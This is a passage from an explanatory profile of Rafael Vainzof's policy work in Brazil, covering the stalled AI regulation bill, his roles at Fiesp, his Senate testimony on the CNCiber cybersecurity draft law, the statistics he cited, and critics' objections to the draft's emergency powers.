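The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) called for a report by 25 November 2025 and a committee vote by December, but the committee missed both dates. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report and that a vote would depend on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

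The copyright question remained unresolved during the delay. In a July request to the Brazilian lawyers' institute, Gandelman (2026) wrote that deputies were discussing whether to delete all or part of the copyright section. She warned that deletion would remove protection from authors and other rights holders. It would also not enact the opt-out Vainzof wanted. Developers and authors would have to resolve disputes over AI training under existing copyright law, including the three-part test he had cited.

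The bill was still under discussion in the Chamber on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). There is no sign that the Chamber had voted on it by early December.

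## What has he done on cybersecurity and AI for Fiesp?

Vainzof has held senior posts in Deseg, Fiesp's Department of Defense and Security, since before he left the Opice Blum firm in 2023. He works on cybersecurity there, speaks for the federation in Congress, and represents business on CNCiber, the National Cybersecurity Committee. He wants Congress to create a central body for cybersecurity, although FecomercioSP opposed a new agency for AI.

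### His posts at Deseg

Deseg's cybersecurity work includes a working group and briefings from outside specialists. Hoepers (2025), in *Prevenção, Detecção e Resposta a Ataques de Ransomware*, explained to an online meeting of the department the basics of defending against ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. She covered the stages of an attack, layered defence, early detection and the need to prepare a response in advance, since a faster response makes recovery cheaper. Hoepers manages CERT.br, the incident response team of the organisation that runs Brazil's .br internet domain.

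Vainzof's title varies between sources. IAPP lists him, during his years at Opice Blum, as director of Deseg and coordinator of its working group on cyber defence and security. Slides for the Senate, made in October 2023 or later, list him as director of Deseg and technical director of the group. A news report on a Fiesp congress lists him as deputy director. By June 2026 he was head (*diretor titular*) of Fiesp's Cybersecurity Division.

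"Director" may have been short for "deputy director", so the titles aren't evidence of a demotion. The 2026 title looks like a promotion, or at least a more specific responsibility, although it is unclear whether the division is part of Deseg.

### The congress and the manual

The congress was the sixth on cybersecurity, data protection and AI governance that Fiesp has held with Ciesp. J1 Diário gives the date only as Tuesday the 29th. Vainzof cited a 2023 survey there, so the congress could have been in August 2023, October 2024, April 2025 or July 2025, when the 29th fell on a Tuesday.

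About 450 people attended. The organisers ran an interactive simulation, issued second editions of three guides and launched a manual, *Resposta a Incidentes Cibernéticos* ("Response to cyber incidents"). Its main advice to a company that has leaked data is to find the root cause, stop the leak and document what happened. These records matter later, when the company has to report to the ANPD or show that it acted carefully.

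Vainzof's only confirmed role at the congress was as a speaker. He said that the LGPD had entered a new phase of regulation and enforcement, and that AI had become crucial to companies' competitiveness. He also cited the survey, in which 75% of companies wanted more transparency and human involvement in decisions about using AI. He may have worked on the manual, since VLK advises clients on incident response plans, but no source lists him as an author.

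### Seven suggestions on AI

Vainzof, in *IA no Cibercime*, gave the Senate seven suggestions on AI policy. The slides are undated and it is unclear which hearing they were for. They cite principles that the G7 countries issued on 30 October 2023, and a forecast that 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026, so late 2023 or 2024 is the best guess. He asked for:

- a national AI plan, with investment, research and training for skilled workers
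- rules on the uses of AI instead of on the technology itself
- a risk-based approach in which each sector assesses its own risks under criteria set by law
- flexible rules, with general guidelines and case-by-case analysis through self-regulation and co-regulation
- rewards for responsible companies, and controlled trials ("sandboxes") for small firms and start-ups
- an active Brazilian role in setting global standards
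- digital sovereignty and international cooperation agreements

The presentation was about cybercrime, but none of these suggestions is specifically about criminals. A fraudster who clones someone's voice won't follow a sector's code of conduct. The second suggestion comes closest to addressing this problem, because fraud is already a crime whatever tools the fraudster uses.

The third suggestion is the most contentious. Vainzof argued that the law shouldn't contain a fixed list of high-risk uses like the one in Bill 2338/2023. Under his plan, if a bank used AI to recognise customers by voice, the law would supply the criteria and the banking sector would decide how risky the practice is. If voice cloning improved, banks could raise the rating without waiting for Congress to amend the law.

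They might also choose not to, since a higher rating would require them to pay for more safeguards. His 2022 plan for industry codes had the same weakness, and the slides don't give any authority the power to overrule a sector.

Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, has found a similar weakness in the government's own cybersecurity. Federal bodies mostly assess themselves and don't generally have to supply evidence. *TCU mantém alerta de alto risco cibernético* (Queiroz, 2026) reports the court's warning that these bodies could overstate their security. An industry that rates its own AI could also overstate its results, and would have a stronger financial motive to do so.

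The passage on risk in his slides closely matches one in FecomercioSP's ten-point paper of August 2023. The match shows that he was willing to present this position under his own name and that the two federations shared it. Because the slides are later than the paper, he may have drafted the passage for FecomercioSP and reused it, or taken it from a text by the federation's council.

### CNCiber and its draft law

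The government created the CNCiber committee by decree in December 2023, partly because it had given up on a larger plan for a national cybersecurity agency. The president's Institutional Security Office (GSI) designed the agency that year with about 800 staff. Officials later cut the plan to about 687 posts, at a cost of some R$540 million a year, but the office of the president's chief of staff never sent it to Congress. Queiroz explains that CNCiber is a forum for coordination and policy, while the agency would have had its own technical staff and the power to regulate and inspect.

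The committee then drafted a general cybersecurity law. Luca Belli, a law professor who took part, said the work took two hours a week for a year and a half. According to Vainzof, representatives of 20 institutions voted unanimously at a meeting in late 2025 to approve a legal framework and a central body. The vote is good evidence of agreement on the principle but weaker evidence of agreement on the details, because other committee members still had reservations about matters such as fines.

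Senator Esperidião Amin introduced Bill 4752/2025. It would create a national policy to protect public data and keep essential services running during digital attacks, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate aponta política nacional contra ataques digitais como prioridade* (2026). The Senate's constitution and justice committee approved the bill in December 2025, and it then went to the science and technology committee.

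*Marco Legal da Cibersegurança* (2026), by the Aliança Multissetorial pela Cibersegurança Nacional, compares the two texts. The alliance, which includes Fiesp and FecomercioSP, wants the Senate to merge the texts.

| | Bill 4752/2025 | CNCiber's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary, with incentives | Binding duties |
| Incident reporting | General principles | A detailed system |
| Suppliers | Little treatment | Specific rules |
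| Penalties | Few details | A structured system |

### His testimony of June 2026

On 30 June 2026, the science and technology committee heard 15 witnesses on the bill. Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião, Extraordinária, da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação* (2026) records that Vainzof spoke by video for both federations. The chair had asked each witness to keep to three minutes.

Vainzof asked the senators to combine the bill with CNCiber's draft and create a central body that would mainly coordinate, give technical guidance and prevent attacks. Only operators of critical infrastructure and essential services, such as electricity and health care, would have legal duties, while everyone else would have good practice to follow.

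Belli's evidence supports the case for a central body. He counted nine sectors with their own cybersecurity rules and no coordination between them. Only the Central Bank and the telecommunications regulator Anatel treated cybersecurity as a priority.

Vainzof's wish to spare everyone else is harder to reconcile with the draft he endorsed, which covers sixteen essential sectors and extends its duties to their direct and indirect suppliers. A small software company that serves a power utility could therefore have binding obligations. He mentioned "occasional adjustments" to the texts but didn't say whether the supplier rule needed one.

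He also supported listing the essential sectors in the law itself, as CNCiber's draft does, although his slides had rejected a fixed legal list of AI risks. The difference is defensible because a country's dependence on electricity and hospitals changes slowly, while new uses of AI appear every few months.

His last two requests would limit the penalties companies could face. First, he warned against punishing a company twice for the same act. If attackers stole a hospital's patient records, the ANPD, a health regulator and the new cybersecurity authority might all try to fine it. The telecommunications association TelComp was similarly worried about duplicate inspections. But two penalties may punish separate failures, such as a hospital's failure to protect its records and its failure to keep its emergency department open.

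Second, he argued that authorities shouldn't automatically blame a company for an incident, but should look at its preparation, diligence, governance and response. This is fair to a company that took sensible precautions and was still breached by a skilled attacker. It may also encourage reporting. Demi Getschko, who heads the organisation behind CERT.br, told the senators that people stop reporting problems if nobody protects their identity. A company that expects a fine has even more reason not to report.

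It is unclear whether Vainzof meant only fines or also compensation. A rule that covered only fines could coexist with strict liability under the Consumer Defence Code, but one that also covered compensation would leave more customers to bear their own losses.

Patrick Rinski of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that compliance can produce documents without reducing risk. He wanted the law to focus on how quickly organisations detect and contain attacks. A regulator that followed Vainzof's test and judged companies by their preparation would need to check that speed as well as their policies.

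### The figures he cited

Vainzof told the senators that cyber incidents and fraud could cost up to 10.5 trillion a year, without giving a currency or a source. The number matches a forecast by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures that cybercrime would cost the world US$10.5 trillion a year by 2025, which may have been his source.

He said digital scams cost Brazil up to R$100 billion a year, again without citing a source. Belli gave the same number at the hearing but presented it as Brazil's losses in the previous year, without limiting it to scams. The alliance's estimate for cybercrime is R$2.3 trillion, 23 times as much. The alliance warns in a note that the method varies from source to source and that readers shouldn't treat the figure as established accounting data.

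Even if the R$100 billion figure is right, it gives his proposal limited support, because most scams target individuals and legal duties on power companies won't stop someone from sending money to a fake relative. Getschko similarly said that national defence and fraud against ordinary citizens need different treatment.

Vainzof also said that AI had cut the time criminals need to exploit a vulnerability from almost 25 days to minutes, and that less than 1% of known vulnerabilities had been fixed. The second claim can't be true of all known vulnerabilities, because software makers routinely publish fixes. He probably meant those that AI had recently found, since he had just mentioned a 27-year-old bug that AI had uncovered.

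A TCU audit reported in October 2026 gives firmer evidence that Brazil has a problem. It covered 239 federal organisations that had completed an assessment of 56 basic security measures. None had fully implemented all 56, although 12 had passed 90%, up from two in the previous audit.

### Criticism of CNCiber's draft

The most detailed criticism came in May 2026 from the research institute IRIS, with a review by the Internet Society's Brazilian chapter. Dutra's *Nota técnica* accepted the need for a better national policy but objected to the powers of the proposed authority. The authority could block internet traffic or disconnect systems for up to 72 hours without a judge's approval. One ground would be a threat to the "stability of national cyberspace", a phrase Dutra thought could be interpreted very broadly.

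This is far more than the coordinating role Vainzof described to the Senate. Emergency powers have a legitimate use, because an attack on a power grid can spread before a court has time to act. Dutra acknowledged this and proposed a closed list of situations, a duty to give technical reasons, and quick judicial confirmation, so that the authority could act first and still answer to a court.

She made three other main criticisms:

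- The draft never mentions encryption, so later regulations could require companies to weaken it or hand over keys.
- Independent researchers who look for security flaws in good faith would have no clear legal protection.
- The federal executive would have fifteen seats on a new national council, against three each for business, civil society and scientific institutions.

Vainzof didn't address these points in his short testimony. The last point affects his own side, because business would have only a small share of the votes.

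Rodrigo Marinho, who runs the free-market Instituto Livre Mercado, also criticized the draft at the hearing. He feared that the 72-hour power could lead to censorship and that the rules on suppliers would drive small companies out of the market. He distrusted new public bodies in general and recalled a promise that the data protection authority would cost nothing and never become a full agency, though it became one in 2026.

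Rodrigo Fragola, a CNCiber member who represented technology companies, supported the merger but wanted fines only as a last resort, for negligence. General Jacy Barbosa Junior of the Defence Ministry called the bill urgent but wanted it to state when an attack turns from a security problem into a matter for national defence. He also feared that compulsory information-sharing could expose weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Coutinho (2026), in *Especialistas defendem mudanças no marco legal da cibersegurança*, reported a consensus that Brazil needed a law and said most of the proposed changes concerned how to organise the system and divide powers.

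### The bill since the hearing

The government has since moved towards the merger that Vainzof and the alliance wanted. *GSI tenta destravar Lei de Cibersegurança antes do recesso do Congresso* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the GSI had brought CNCiber's draft closer to the Senate's text by 25 November 2026. The new version included a national programme for digital security and resilience, and let towns with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants choose whether to join. The GSI planned to put it to 18 ministers on 2 December.

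The choice of a central body was still open. *GSI defende aprovação urgente de marco legal de cibersegurança* (Bucco, 2026) reported that Anatel had offered to take the role in June. Using an existing regulator would be cheaper than building a new one, but Anatel's expertise is in telecommunications, and the law would also cover banks, ports and hospitals.

On 25 November, the Senate's foreign relations and defence committee approved a report recommending a separate agency with its own budget, according to Senado Notícias' *CRE recomenda criação de agência nacional para prevenir ataques digitais* (2026). The report also recommended combining Amin's proposals with those of another senator, Jaques Wagner.

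On 3 December, President Lula created a Ministry of Public Security and made it responsible for fighting cybercrime, which added another body to the negotiations. A day later, the GSI was still trying to settle its proposal, according to *Lula redesenha o poder sobre a segurança digital* (Queiroz, 2026). Brazil still had neither the general cybersecurity law nor the central body that CNCiber had voted for a year earlier.
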